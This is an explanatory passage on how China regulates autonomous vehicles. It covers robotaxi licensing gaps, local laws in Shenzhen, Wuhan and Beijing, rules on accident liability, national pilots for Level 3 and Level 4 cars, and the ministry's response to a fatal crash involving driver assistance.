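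Successful testing of driverless taxis exposed a gap in the law on paid service. Geng and Zhou (2023), in *自动驾驶出租车监管制度探析*, point out that national rules did not say whether the operator of a driverless taxi needed a transport licence, or which one. Some cities therefore refused to let companies charge fares, saying that no higher law supported it. Soft law could not solve this, because a guideline cannot grant a licence. They proposed formal permits, with a sandbox for the vehicle technology and with test results serving as evidence of safety.

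**Local legislation.** Shenzhen's regulation took effect in August 2022. Caixin's *How Regulators Can Pave the Road for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported that Wuhan's followed on 1 March 2025 and Beijing's on 1 April. In *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025) defend starting with local rules, arguing that conditions were not yet right for a national law. Local rules let the country compare several approaches and limit the damage from a bad one, but a car may face different rules when it crosses a city boundary.

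Liability is the clearest case. *Comparative Study on the Liability Rules for Traffic Accidents of Autonomous Vehicles* finds that most local rules cover it only in general terms. Under the more specific ones, liability depends on whether the automated system was on when the crash happened. If it was off, ordinary traffic law applies to the driver. If it was on, product liability should apply in principle, though the study finds that product liability rules need additions. Shenzhen requires cars to store at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident, including the driving mode, so that investigators can tell whether the system was on.

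Cao's version of product liability would make the victim's claim easier in the second case. Criminal law is less settled. Wei Chao argues in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* that a manufacturer can be guilty when a design defect causes a crash, even if nobody can explain the algorithm's decision, but that a user who reasonably trusted the car should not be.

**National approval.** In November 2023, four ministries opened a pilot for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within a defined area. In June 2024 they named nine consortia to take part. By then, according to Wei, fully driverless services were already running on a large scale in cities including Wuhan, Chongqing, Beijing and Shenzhen. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, each only for certain roads.

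Regulators were slower to act on Level 2 driver assistance, a simpler technology. These systems steer and brake but leave the driver responsible, so buyers could use them without a test permit. Caixin reported that 55.7% of passenger cars sold in China in early 2024 had them. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems can do and to test them more thoroughly. The ministry responded quickly to the crash, but millions of drivers already had the technology.

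Permits and approvals show regulatory progress but don't measure how safe the cars are. The kind of accident reports Cao wants would give regulators the number of serious crashes. To judge whether to loosen or tighten the rules, regulators would also need to know how far the cars had driven and how often human drivers crash on the same roads.
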